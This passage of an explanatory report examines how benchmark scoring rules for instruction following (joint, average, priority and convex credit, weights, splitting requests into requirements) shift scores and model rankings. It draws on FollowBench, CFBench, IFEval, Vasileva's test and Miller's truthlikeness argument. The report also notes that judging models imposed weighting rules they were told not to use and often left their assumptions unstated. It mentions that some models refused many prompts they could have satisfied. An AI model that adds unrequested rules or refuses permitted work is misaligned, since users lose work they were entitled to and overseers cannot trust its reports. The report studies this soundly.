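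$$\text{score} = 0.5 + 0.5A, \qquad \text{PSR}_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if score} > 0.8\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The final rate is the average of these ones and zeros over all prompts. Zhang and colleagues based the threshold of 0.8 on user feedback about how much non-compliance people tolerate.

The formula is simpler than it looks. The score exceeds 0.8 exactly when $A$ exceeds 0.6, so an answer passes if it meets every primary requirement and more than 60 percent of the secondary ones. How many misses that allows depends on the length of the list:

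| Secondary requirements | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses allowed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When a prompt has one or two secondary requirements, the rule works the same as all-or-nothing credit. CFBench prompts average about 4.2 requirements, about 1.8 of them primary, so many prompts allow few or no misses.

Suppose the shop's primary requirements are valid JSON and the order number. E fails at once. D meets both but only one of the two secondary requirements, so it scores 0.75 and also fails, even though the software can use it. If the shop had also asked for prices in pounds and D had used pounds, D would have met two of three secondary requirements, scored 0.83 and passed. Adding an easy requirement can therefore turn a failure into a success, which can't happen under all-or-nothing credit.

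An answer that meets every requirement always passes the threshold, so the priority rate is never lower than the joint rate. The difference between them is the share of prompts on which the answer passes despite missing a secondary requirement. For DeepSeek-R1, the priority rate was 78.3 percent and the joint rate was 69.9 percent, a difference of 8.4 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that users are more tolerant of missed secondary requirements when a prompt has many requirements. They base this on how the priority rate changes with the length of the list, but the formula already allows more misses on longer lists. The rate's agreement with three experts' ratings of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model (a kappa of 0.77) is better evidence that it reflects people's views.

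A priority rule can still allow partial credit. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, gives each task weighted criteria, and the task's author can mark some of them as "blockers". If an answer fails a blocker, its score is capped, for example at 0.60. If valid JSON were a blocker with that cap, the version of E that met 19 of 20 requirements would drop from 0.95 to 0.60. The benchmark also has "gates", such as leaving the project's existing tests untouched. Gates carry no weight, and success on other criteria can't make up for failing one.

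### Paying more for the last requirement

A score can also depart from proportional credit without treating any requirement as special. Since 2025, Vietnam's national school-leaving examination has included questions with four statements that candidates mark true or false. The number of correct judgements determines the credit:

| Correct statements | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
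| Examination mark | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Proportional credit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is convex credit, meaning it rises faster as an answer gets closer to completely right. The first correct statement adds 0.10 points and the last adds 0.50. Someone who tosses a coin for each statement would average 0.31 points per question, compared with 0.50 under proportional credit and 0.06 under all-or-nothing credit.

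Within a single question, the examination mark ranks answers in the same order as proportional credit, because more correct statements always earn more. The two scales differ only in how much each additional correct statement adds. Preferential independence concerns only order, so it can't be used to choose between them. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) similarly criticizes published decision analyses that use preferential independence to justify a sum but never mention the further assumptions needed about strength of preference. Those assumptions matter once a test averages over questions, because the average depends on how much each correct statement adds.

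Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, scored eight models by the official rules. Their shortfall measure is the average amount by which the examination mark falls below proportional credit. If a model gets $a_q$ statements right on question $q$, out of $Q$ questions, then

$$\text{SF} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\bigl(0.25\,a_q - \text{ladder}[a_q]\bigr)$$

where "ladder" is the row of examination marks above. The gap is 0.15 for one correct statement, 0.25 for two or three, and 0 for none or all four.

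On the 2026 biology paper, the model Qwen3.5-27B got 11 of 16 statements right, the same number as a fixed pattern of true and false answers that the researchers submitted without reading the questions.

| | Correct on each question | Proportional credit | Examination mark | Shortfall per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Fixed pattern | 2, 4, 1, 4 | 2.75 | 2.35 | 0.10 |

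The pattern scored higher because its mistakes fell on fewer questions. Convex credit, like the joint satisfaction rate, gives higher scores when mistakes are concentrated this way. Here the higher score came from luck, but four questions are too few to judge the rule in general.

Across all the papers, the results were:

| | Statements correct | Examination points per question | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
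| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6% | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.6% | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6% | 0.597 | 0.159 |

Nguyen and colleagues stress that accuracy doesn't determine the shortfall. A model with Sonnet 5's accuracy could score anywhere from 0.869 to 0.932 points per question, depending on how its mistakes are distributed across questions. But accuracy does limit the shortfall. A single mistake on a question loses 0.25 points more than it would under proportional credit, and further mistakes on the same question don't widen that gap. So for a model that gets at least three quarters of the statements right, the shortfall can't exceed the share of statements it gets wrong.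 That limit is 0.065 for Sonnet 5, whose shortfall came close to it, and 0.074 for Qwen3.5-27B, whose shortfall didn't.

The differences between neighbouring models are small. The papers contain 84 of these questions, so Qwen3.5-27B's lead of 0.003 over Sonnet 5 is about a quarter of a point in total. A few responses from the open models were cut off or unreadable and scored zero, which lowers accuracy without adding to the shortfall.

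Nguyen and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-27B fell from the 90th to the 77th percentile of 2025 history candidates when official marking replaced proportional marking. The higher figure compares the model's proportional mark with the candidates' official marks. Proportional credit would have raised the candidates' marks too, so the change in marking probably lowered the model's standing by fewer than 13 percentile points.

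For the shop, the examination's scale gives D and E 0.50 each. It deducts more for a near miss than proportional credit does, but both depend only on how many requirements are met.

### Unequal weights

The obvious way to separate D from E is to give valid JSON a larger weight than the word limit. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for unequal weights with a question about the capital of France. One answer names Paris. Another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher because it meets two minor criteria, while the right answer meets only the essential one.

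Yang and colleagues have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and say which matters more. Each judgement means that the more important criterion should weigh $\alpha$ times as much as the other, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number above 1. They then calculate the weights that best fit all the comparisons. If correctness is judged more important than two minor criteria, and those two tie, the weights are in the ratio $\alpha : 1 : 1$. A correct answer that fails both minor criteria then outscores a wrong answer that meets both only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2. With ten minor criteria, $\alpha$ would have to be greater than 10, so a fixed ratio doesn't protect an essential requirement on a long list.

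An essential requirement outweighs all the others combined only if it has more than half of the total weight, and only one requirement can have that much. Several requirements can still form a strict order of priority. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each requirement outweighs all those below it combined, and the score is still a sum. But weights can't express dependence between requirements, such as a rule that an answer earns nothing unless it meets both of two requirements. If valid JSON has a weight of 0.6 and the order number has a weight of 0.4, an unreadable file that contains the number still earns 0.4.

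Evidence on how much weighting helps is mixed. On six tests, scoring with Yang and colleagues' weights identified the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 points more often than scoring with equal weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), however, found no consistent gain from weighting criteria or arranging them in a hierarchy.

### The scorer's judgement

All of these rules except the Vietnamese scale require someone to decide which requirements are essential or which depend on others. A critic could reasonably object that the scores then partly reflect the scorer's opinions. Wen and colleagues' annotators may see a dependence where a user sees two separate tasks, and a developer could choose weights that favour its own model. In *Step 5*, a European Commission training presentation on combining indicators into a single index, Kovacic warns that weights can strongly affect scores and ranks,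 that stakeholders may disagree about them, and that no weighting scheme suits every case.

Equal weights involve a judgement too, because the weights in a weighted sum determine how far meeting one requirement makes up for failing another. Giving every requirement $1/n$ implies that meeting the word limit makes up exactly for breaking the JSON, and the shop never said that. Equal weights are easy to state and, once the list of requirements is fixed, hard to manipulate. Those are good reasons for a benchmark to adopt them as a convention, but they aren't evidence that the requirements matter equally.

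Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) make this argument formally in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. They compare two answers that explain how to get to a campus, using four criteria. The first answer meets two of the criteria by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. The second meets the other two by recommending a single option and staying within 12 words. If the first pair of criteria weigh 0.35 each and the second pair 0.15 each, the first answer scores 0.70 and the second 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the scores, so the criteria alone don't determine which answer is better.

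Their remedy is to declare a winner only if it wins under every set of weights that the stated rules allow. Let $x_k$ be the first answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the second answer's. The first answer wins if

$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

where $W$ is the set of permitted weights. D and E differ only on valid JSON, which D has, and the word limit, which E meets. The sum is therefore the weight of valid JSON minus the weight of the word limit. If the shop has said nothing about weights, this could be positive or negative, and there is no winner. If the shop says that valid JSON matters more than the word limit, D wins whatever the exact numbers are. So the scorer may need to add only one modest and explicit judgement.

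Judging models often add a rule for weighing criteria without being asked. Pan and colleagues gave six open models the exact verdicts on pairs of answers and told them not to use weights, priorities or majority voting. When each answer was better on some criterion, the models were supposed to call the comparison undecided, but they named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of these cases. The researchers then swapped the order of the answers to see which choices were stable. All 577 stable choices went to the answer that was better on more criteria, as equal weights would give. Models that reasoned before answering almost never named a winner in these conflicts when they had exact verdicts. But when GPT-6.1-sol judged the texts themselves and had no rule for weighing the criteria, it did not state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8 percent of conflicts.

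A judgement about how much each criterion matters can be wrong even when it is stated openly. Pan and colleagues added explicit limits on the weights for HUMAINE, a set of human ratings, which settled an extra 2.5 percent of comparisons. These results contradicted the raters' overall preferences 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent when one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

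Their method also assumes a weighted sum, so it leaves out dependencies between requirements. Leaving them out is also a judgement, because a plain sum is the case of Lv and colleagues' formula in which every $\lambda$ is 1. For the shop, the order number would then keep its full value even in a file that the software can't open.

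## How the scoring rule changes the ranking of models

A new scoring rule can raise or lower every score on a test without changing the order of the models. It can also change the order. Suppose a test has ten prompts with four requirements each. Model A meets exactly three requirements on every prompt. Model B meets all four on six prompts and only one on the other four.

| | Model A | Model B |
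|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 30 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Average satisfaction rate | 75% | 70% |
| Joint satisfaction rate | 0% | 60% |
| Vietnamese examination scale | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Model A leads on the average rate and model B on the joint rate. Both rankings are valid, since A leaves fewer faults to repair and B gives more answers that are usable as they are.

B also leads on the Vietnamese scale, which is convex, but some convex scales put A ahead. For example, on a scale that gives no credit for the first requirement met and a third of a point for each one after that, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.60. The ranking depends on how steeply credit rises for the last requirements. If credit is the share of requirements met, raised to some power, A leads up to a power of about 1.5 and B leads above that.

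### When no rule can change the order

Some pairs of models keep their order under any reasonable rule. Let $f(k)$ be the credit for an answer that meets $k$ of $n$ requirements, and let $G(k)$ be the share of a model's answers that meet at least $k$. An answer that meets three requirements collects the first three steps in credit, so the model's average score is

$$f(0) + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[f(k)-f(k-1)\bigr]\,G(k)$$

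If a rule never lowers credit for meeting more requirements, none of the steps in square brackets is negative. A model whose $G(k)$ is at least as high as another's for every $k$ therefore scores at least as high under every such rule. Statisticians call this condition stochastic dominance. It is also necessary, because if the other model has the higher $G(k)$ at even one $k$, that model scores higher under a rule that gives full credit for meeting at least $k$ requirements and none for meeting fewer.

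| Share of answers that meet at least | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Neither model dominates the other. The average rate is the mean of a row and the joint rate is the row's last entry, so the two rates summarize the same four numbers differently.

When a test mixes prompts of different lengths, the result still holds if one model dominates at each length, because both models answer the same prompts. The result applies only to scoring rules that count how many requirements an answer meets. If some requirements carry more weight than others, or depend on others, the score also depends on which ones the answer meets.

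Benchmarks seldom publish the share of prompts on which a model meets each possible number of requirements. If a model leads on either the joint rate or the average rate but trails on the other, neither model dominates. A model that leads on both may still not dominate. But on prompts with two requirements, no convex rule that runs from 0 to 1 can overturn a lead on both, because every such rule gives a weighted average of the two rates.

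The average rate alone determines which of two models has the better joint rate only when the gap between them is large. Suppose each prompt lists four requirements, and one model misses 5 percent of requirements while another misses 20 percent. The first model fails at most 20 percent of prompts and the second at least 20 percent, so the first can't fall behind on the joint rate. With $n$ requirements per prompt, the weaker model has to miss at least $n$ times as many requirements to guarantee this order, and neighbours in a ranking are rarely that far apart.

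### Small reversals on FollowBench and CFBench

FollowBench is a convenient place to look for reversals because all its prompts at a given level have the same number of requirements. Jiang and colleagues averaged each rate over the five levels. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-Chat-72B take the first three places on both rates. Seven of the other ten models change places:

| | Joint rate | Place | Average rate | Place |
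|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-13B | 52.5 | 4 | 60.7 | 5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.1 | 5 | 60.8 | 4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 49.2 | 6 | 56.4 | 7 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 47.5 | 7 | 55.9 | 8 |
| Qwen-14B | 47.3 | 8 | 57.3 | 6 |
| Qwen-7B | 40.6 | 11 | 52.1 | 12 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 40.2 | 12 | 53.6 | 11 |

Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and only four of those pairs change order when the scoring rule changes: WizardLM-13B with Vicuna-13B, Qwen-14B with each of the two LLaMA2 models above, and Qwen-7B with Baichuan2-7B. In all four, the models are less than two points apart on both rates.

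The five-level averages include level 1, where the two rates are identical. At level 5 alone, six pairs of models reverse order and the gaps are wider. LLaMA2-13B is fourth on the joint rate, with 38.1 percent, and seventh on the average rate. Vicuna-13B is 4.1 points behind it on the joint rate but 1.4 points ahead on the average rate. The benchmark's third measure, the number of levels a model passes in a row, moves ChatGLM3-6B from last place to eleventh because it does comparatively well at level 1, where the count starts.

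Zhang and colleagues average CFBench scores per prompt, so longer prompts get no extra weight. On the 500 hard prompts, DeepSeek-V3 leads o1-preview by 83.1 to 81.4 percent on the average rate, but o1-preview leads by 46.2 to 46.0 percent on the joint rate, a difference of one prompt. The reversal is larger between Qwen2-72B and GLM-4 on the same set. Qwen2-72B is 0.6 points ahead on the average rate and 3.0 points behind on the joint rate.

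The priority rate, which forgives some misses on secondary requirements, produces further reversals. ERNIE-4-Turbo leads GPT-4-Turbo by seven prompts on this rate, but trails it on both other rates, including by 19 prompts on the joint rate. A reader can't predict this reversal from how many requirements each model missed, because the priority rate depends on which ones the model missed.

### Which reversals could be chance

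A different selection of prompts would have given slightly different scores. For a joint rate $J$ on $N$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{N}}$$

A score of 77 percent on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the 95 percent interval extends about 3.5 points in each direction. If two models scored near 77 percent and their results were independent, a gap of about 5 points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

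Models that answer the same prompts tend to fail on some of the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. Only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails affect the gap. If there are $d$ of these, the standard error of the lead is about $\sqrt{d}$ prompts when the models are close. o1-preview leads DeepSeek-V3 by one prompt on the hard prompts. Even if their results differed on only 25 of those prompts, the standard error of that lead would be five prompts.

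Chance could also explain the FollowBench reversals, since a reversal requires two real gaps in opposite directions, which is harder to establish than one. With 820 prompts and a score near 50 percent, the standard error is about 1.7 points if the prompts are independent, and 3.9 points if the five versions of each instruction always succeed or fail together. The actual standard error is probably between the two, and every reversal on the five-level averages involves gaps of less than two points. Level 5 has only 164 prompts, so LLaMA2-13B's lead of 4.1 points over Vicuna-13B there could also be due to chance.

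The two rates also differ in how well they detect real differences between models. Suppose each prompt has five independent requirements and two models differ slightly in how often they meet each one. If both models meet about 90 percent of the requirements, the joint rate needs roughly 25 percent more prompts than the average rate to detect the difference. If they meet about 50 percent, it needs about six times as many, because only about 3 percent of answers meet all five. So on a hard test, a change in ranking under the joint rate is more likely to be noise.

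These calculations cover only the choice of prompts. Judging errors and randomness in the models' answers add further uncertainty.

### Large reversals in Vasileva's test

Vasileva's test has about 4,080 satisfiable prompts, so its standard errors are below one point, much smaller than its reversals. Of 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third on the joint rate and eleventh on the average rate, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks seventh on the joint rate and fourteenth on the average rate. Vasileva takes such differences to show that some models combine requirements more reliably than others.

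Part of the difference comes from how prompts are weighted, not from how requirements are combined. Her average is pooled across requirements, so long prompts count more in it than in the joint rate. This hurts Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular, which ranks second on prompts with one requirement, at 90.5 percent, but eleventh on prompts with twelve, at 17.9 percent.

Her results for each list length make it possible to separate the two effects. If all twelve lengths count equally, Gemini rises from eleventh to ninth on the average rate. But the joint rate doesn't weight the lengths equally, because the test has more short prompts than long ones. The fair comparison is with a per-prompt average, which requires the number of prompts of each length, and Vasileva doesn't list these. About 500 prompts at each length up to six and about 180 at each length from seven to twelve would match her total and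 reproduce 12 of her 15 pooled averages to within about 0.2 points. By that estimate, the longer prompts are a quarter of the test but count for half of the pooled average.

| Percent (place) | Joint rate | Pooled average | Per-prompt average, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4 (3) | 42.1 (11) | 56.1 (5) |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 31.6 (4) | 55.6 (4) | 65.7 (3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.1 (5) | 56.6 (3) | 63.1 (4) |
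| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23.2 (6) | 35.6 (12) | 49.3 (10) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4 (7) | 22.4 (14) | 34.9 (14) |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.8 (8) | 34.0 (13) | 45.5 (13) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.3 (9) | 49.4 (5) | 55.6 (6) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4 (12) | 46.4 (6) | 51.1 (7) |

Pooling therefore accounts for about six of the eight places between Gemini's two ranks. Even apart from pooling, the two scores clearly rank Gemini and Claude 4.6 Opus in opposite orders. Gemini trails Claude by almost 10 points on the per-prompt average but leads it by 7.8 points, or about seven standard errors, on the joint rate.

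Pooling also produced an odd result for DeepSeek, whose two published rates are both 22.4 percent. If both rates weighted prompts the same way, equal rates would mean that every DeepSeek answer met either all its requirements or none. When prompts are weighted equally, the gap between the two rates is about 12 points for DeepSeek and about 17 for Gemini, whose published rates differ by only 2.7. Vasileva attributes both small published gaps to missing answer tags, but the difference in weighting is at least as important.

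Missing tags help explain the remaining reversals, because they could make a response fail many requirements at once. Gemini left them out of 53 percent of its responses, about twice DeepSeek's share. Refusals have a similar effect, since a refusal misses most of the requirements, while a failed attempt may miss only one or two. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, whereas the Llama models, Grok 4.1 and Flash-Lite refused fewer than 1 percent of theirs.

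Switching from the joint rate to the pooled average reverses the order of 31 of the 105 pairs of models, and switching to the estimated per-prompt average reverses about 21. Nineteen of those 21 involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 Pro. So most of these reversals come from models that sometimes fail all of a prompt's requirements at once, through a refusal or a formatting failure. These models may be no better than the others at keeping track of many requirements.

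Whether these models deserve their higher places depends on how much harm a failed answer does. A refusal is useless to someone who could have edited a near miss, but it may be better for the shop, which can detect a refusal more easily than a file with one wrong field. Both rates score a refusal the same as a bad answer that meets the same requirements.

Vasileva defends the joint ranking with a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. The Rasch model gave the same order as the joint rate. But a Rasch model always ranks test takers who answer the same questions by the number they pass, so the agreement was close to guaranteed. Since the Rasch model used only all-or-nothing results, the agreement can't be evidence for preferring those results to the average rate.

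### Tests where the order held

Other studies found that the scoring rule made little difference. *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video generators on 204 laboratory tasks. Each generator received a picture of a workspace and a written instruction, such as pressing a button to reset a digital scale to zero, and had to produce a video of the procedure. A judging model then checked each video against an average of 13 requirements for single steps and 18.6 for longer procedures.

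The overall score is the product of several parts. One is core quality, which falls with each missed requirement, and falls more for more important ones. Another is a completion factor, which is 1 if the video meets every critical requirement, 0.5 if it misses one, and 0 if it misses more. The overall score is also 0 if the video breaks the continuity of the scene or shows something unsafe.

Fu and colleagues changed the formula in three ways. They measured misses as a share of the total weight on the list, gave half credit for completion when a video missed up to a fifth of its critical requirements, and then combined the two changes. The order of the eight generators stayed the same each time. A stricter version, which gave zero for any critical miss, swapped only the last two, Cosmos3 Nano and LingBot Video, whose original scores were 19.4 and 19.5.

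They conclude that the ranking is robust to the scoring formula. That holds for the formulas they tried, but all of them multiply by a completion factor that drops to zero after a few critical misses. None is close to proportional credit. Core quality on its own, without the completion factor, gives a different order at the top:

| | Core quality | Overall score | Overall score, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
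| Wan 3.0 | 81.0 | 44.4 | 38.3 |
| MiniMax H3 | 79.8 | 46.3 | 40.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 78.7 | 45.1 | 39.1 |

Wan 3.0 ranks first on core quality but third overall. This reversal may also be due to chance, because the gaps are small for a test of 204 tasks. With that many tasks, an overall score near 46 has a standard error of up to 3.5 points.

The choice of judge mattered more than the formula. When Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, Wan 3.0 moved from third place to first, nearly 9 points ahead of MiniMax H3. Human raters put Wan 3.0 third, 7 points behind MiniMax H3. Vasileva found that the output limit had a similarly large effect. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when she raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The other models kept the lower limit, so Claude's second place is partly due to its higher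 one.

*From Structure to Validity* kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they combined into a score. Two judging models supplied the verdicts, and the paper measured how often the higher-scoring answer was the one people preferred.

| Percent of pairs judged correctly | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list with importance weights | 73.20 | 73.00 |
| Hierarchy | 72.60 | 71.33 |
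| Flat list, alternative weights | 72.20 | 73.27 |
| Hierarchy, alternative weights | 72.53 | 71.33 |

The differences in accuracy are all below two points, but rules with similar accuracy can still make different choices. Two rules that are each right on 73 percent of pairs could in principle disagree on 54 percent of them, if they made their mistakes on different pairs. The experiment also compared only different weightings and hierarchies, not an all-or-nothing rule, and it ranked the answers in each pair instead of ranking models. A ranking of models averages over many answers, so disagreements about single answers may cancel out or add up.

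The results are easier to compare as counts of reversed pairs:

| Comparison | Pairs of models | Pairs that reverse |
|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, joint and average rates, all levels | 78 | 4 |
| FollowBench, the same at level 5 | 78 | 6 |
| CFBench, joint and average rates, all prompts | 120 | 3 |
| CFBench, the same on hard prompts | 120 | 4 |
| Vasileva, joint rate and pooled average | 105 | 31 |
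| Vasileva, joint rate and estimated per-prompt average | 105 | about 21 |
| Vasileva, yes/no and graded checks | 105 | 3 |
| LabInstruct, original and strict scores | 28 | 1 |
| LabInstruct, core quality and overall score | 28 | 3 |

Most of the contrast comes from differences in how the models fail. If each model met requirements independently at a constant rate $p$, the joint rate $p^n$ would rank the models in the same order as $p$. The order would also stay the same if every model's misses clustered to a similar degree. For the ranking to reverse, the model with the lower average must have misses that cluster enough more than the other's to make up for that lower average. Refusals and missing tags can cause such clustering. Longer lists of requirements leave more room for a reversal.

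Some kinds of rule change also affect the ranking more than others. Replacing yes/no checks with graded ones in Vasileva's test reversed only three pairs, all among Qwen 3 and two Llama models whose scores were within about a point of each other. Both versions summed credit across requirements. The *LabInstruct* variants, which were stricter, also produced similar rankings to one another. The order changed most when an all-or-nothing score replaced a sum, and when the weight given to long prompts changed.

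### Averaging IFEval's four scores

Some reports average the results of several scoring rules instead of choosing one. Inspect Evals, for example, averages IFEval's strict and loose scores at both the prompt and instruction levels. Averaging the 2023 results of Zhou and colleagues this way gives 81.3 for GPT-4 and 51.2 for PaLM 2 S.

Neither number is a pass rate, since GPT-4 did not pass 81.3 percent of any set of prompts or requirements. The mean is a separate scoring rule, and its weights follow from IFEval's 541 prompts and 834 requirements. An answer that passes the strict check on a requirement also passes the loose one, which adds 0.060 points to the mean. If the answer meets all of the prompt's requirements, the mean rises by another 0.092 points. The last requirement met on a prompt therefore adds about two and a half times as much as each earlier one.

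| Requirements met on a prompt with three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points added to the mean of the four scores | 0 | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.272 |

This is convex credit. Nobody chose its steepness, which depends on the ratio of prompts to requirements in the test, so the same formula would reward completing a prompt differently on a benchmark with a different ratio. A prompt with three requirements counts 1.8 times as much as a prompt with one. It would count the same under a per-prompt average and three times as much under a pooled average. A requirement that passes only the loose check earns half as much as one that passes both the loose and strict checks.

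Averaging the two rates can also produce a ranking that neither gives alone. On FollowBench, the mean of the joint and average rates puts WizardLM-13B ahead of Vicuna-13B, as the joint rate does, but Baichuan2-7B ahead of Qwen-7B, as the average rate does. Qwen-14B trails two LLaMA2 models on the joint rate and leads both on the average rate, and the mean places it between them. Vasileva tried the geometric mean of her two rates, the square root of their product, which ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro fourth, although the model is third on one rate and eleventh on the other. She warns that the model's balanced scores reflect missing tags more than real strength.

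Scores can't be compared directly when one report uses the mean and another uses the prompt-level strict score. The mean was 4.4 points higher than the prompt-level strict score for GPT-4 in 2023 and 8.2 points higher for PaLM 2 S, so subtracting a fixed amount can't convert one into the other. If a developer had reported GPT-4's mean of 81.3, GPT-4 would have appeared to beat a model with a prompt-level strict score of 80, even though its own prompt-level strict score was 76.9.

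## How the division into requirements changes the score

To give partial credit, someone has to divide the request into a list of requirements. Two people can divide it differently and still agree on which answers meet every requirement. Proportional credit may then give the same incomplete answer a different score under each list.

### Paying twice for one success

InFoBench, for example, scores answers to its hotel prompt with eight questions. One asks whether the text includes hotel reviews, and another asks whether it includes exactly 10 reviews from 10 different customers. An answer that passes the stricter question must also pass the easier one, so Qin and colleagues give two points for the ten reviews. A single failure can also count several times. An answer without a summary loses three of the eight points, because separate questions ask whether there is a summary, whether it has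 two sentences and whether it captures the key points.

Overlapping requirements can decide which of two answers ranks higher. In the shop's example, answer D has 60 words, over the limit of 50, and answer E lacks its final bracket, so both score 3/4. Suppose the shop adds "at most 55 words" to the list. Any text that meets the limit of 50 also meets this one, so the request hasn't changed, but D now scores 3/5 and E scores 4/5. If the shop instead adds "ends with a closing bracket", which is always true of valid JSON for an order, D scores 4/5 and E scores 3/5. Under all-or-nothing credit, both answers score 0 whichever item the shop adds.

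An overlapping question can still be useful, because asking whether there are any reviews separates an answer with nine reviews from one with none. Together, the two questions about reviews form a scale from 0 to 2 points. But nobody decided that the reviews should count twice as much as, say, the length of the summary.

Several recent projects try to remove overlap between criteria. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) had experts put each fact in exactly one criterion, because redundancy inflates the penalty for a single error. *CriterAlign* (2026) has a model reject a new criterion if it is a narrower or broader version of an existing one, or if existing criteria cover at least 70 percent of its meaning. It isn't clear how anyone would measure a percentage of meaning without first dividing the meaning into parts. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026)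 uses a cleaner test, in which each new criterion must be able to fail while all the others pass, and "Includes hotel reviews" does not meet it.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has models write criteria from the viewpoints of different roles and removes only exact duplicates. If several roles emphasise similar things, that may be a sign that those things matter. Repetition is a reasonable way to find out what is important, but a stated weight would express it more explicitly.

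The problem is worse when the division depends on the answer. Some tests of factual accuracy split a model's text into claims and report the share that are true. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden can get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

### Miller's argument

Removing overlap between requirements isn't enough to fix the score, for a reason that comes from a debate in the philosophy of science about what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes this debate in detail.

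In 1963 Karl Popper proposed comparing theories by their true and false consequences. A theory is closer to the truth if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing any true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Adding a true consequence to a false theory always adds a false one too. Many philosophers blamed double counting, since Popper included every consequence, however much it repeated the others.

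A natural repair is to count only basic features. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A report of cold, rainy and windy weather makes one mistake, and a report of cold, dry and still weather makes three. Miller objected in *The accuracy of predictions* (1975) and other papers that the count depends on which features are basic. Call the weather Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and these three facts together imply that it is rainy and windy.

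| Report | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

The order reverses. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one vocabulary, even if "Minnesotan" looks like an artificial compound of two simpler features. Someone who starts with "hot" and "Minnesotan" can define "rainy" in the same way, as weather that is either both hot and Minnesotan or neither.

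The difficulty also arises outside Popper's problem. Fitelson's *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2012) applies a variant of Miller's argument to the accuracy of degrees of belief. Titelbaum's *Not Enough There There* (2010) argues that similar trouble affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence.

### Two lists for one request

The argument carries over to requests. Suppose a shop wants its replies in English, with prices in dollars and dates in the US format. Each feature has two options, and French goes with euros and French dates. There are at least two ways to list what the shop wants:

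- **Fixed list:** reply in English, use dollars, use US dates.
- **Matching list:** reply in English, use the currency that matches the language, use the date format that matches the language.

A reply that meets everything on either list meets everything on the other, and neither list has any overlap by the test in *Rubrics on Trial*, because each requirement can fail on its own. Yet the proportional scores can differ:

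| Reply | Fixed list | Matching list | All-or-nothing credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, dollars, US dates | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| English, euros, US dates | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| French, dollars, US dates | 2/3 | 0/3 | 0 |
| French, euros, US dates | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| French, euros, French dates | 0/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

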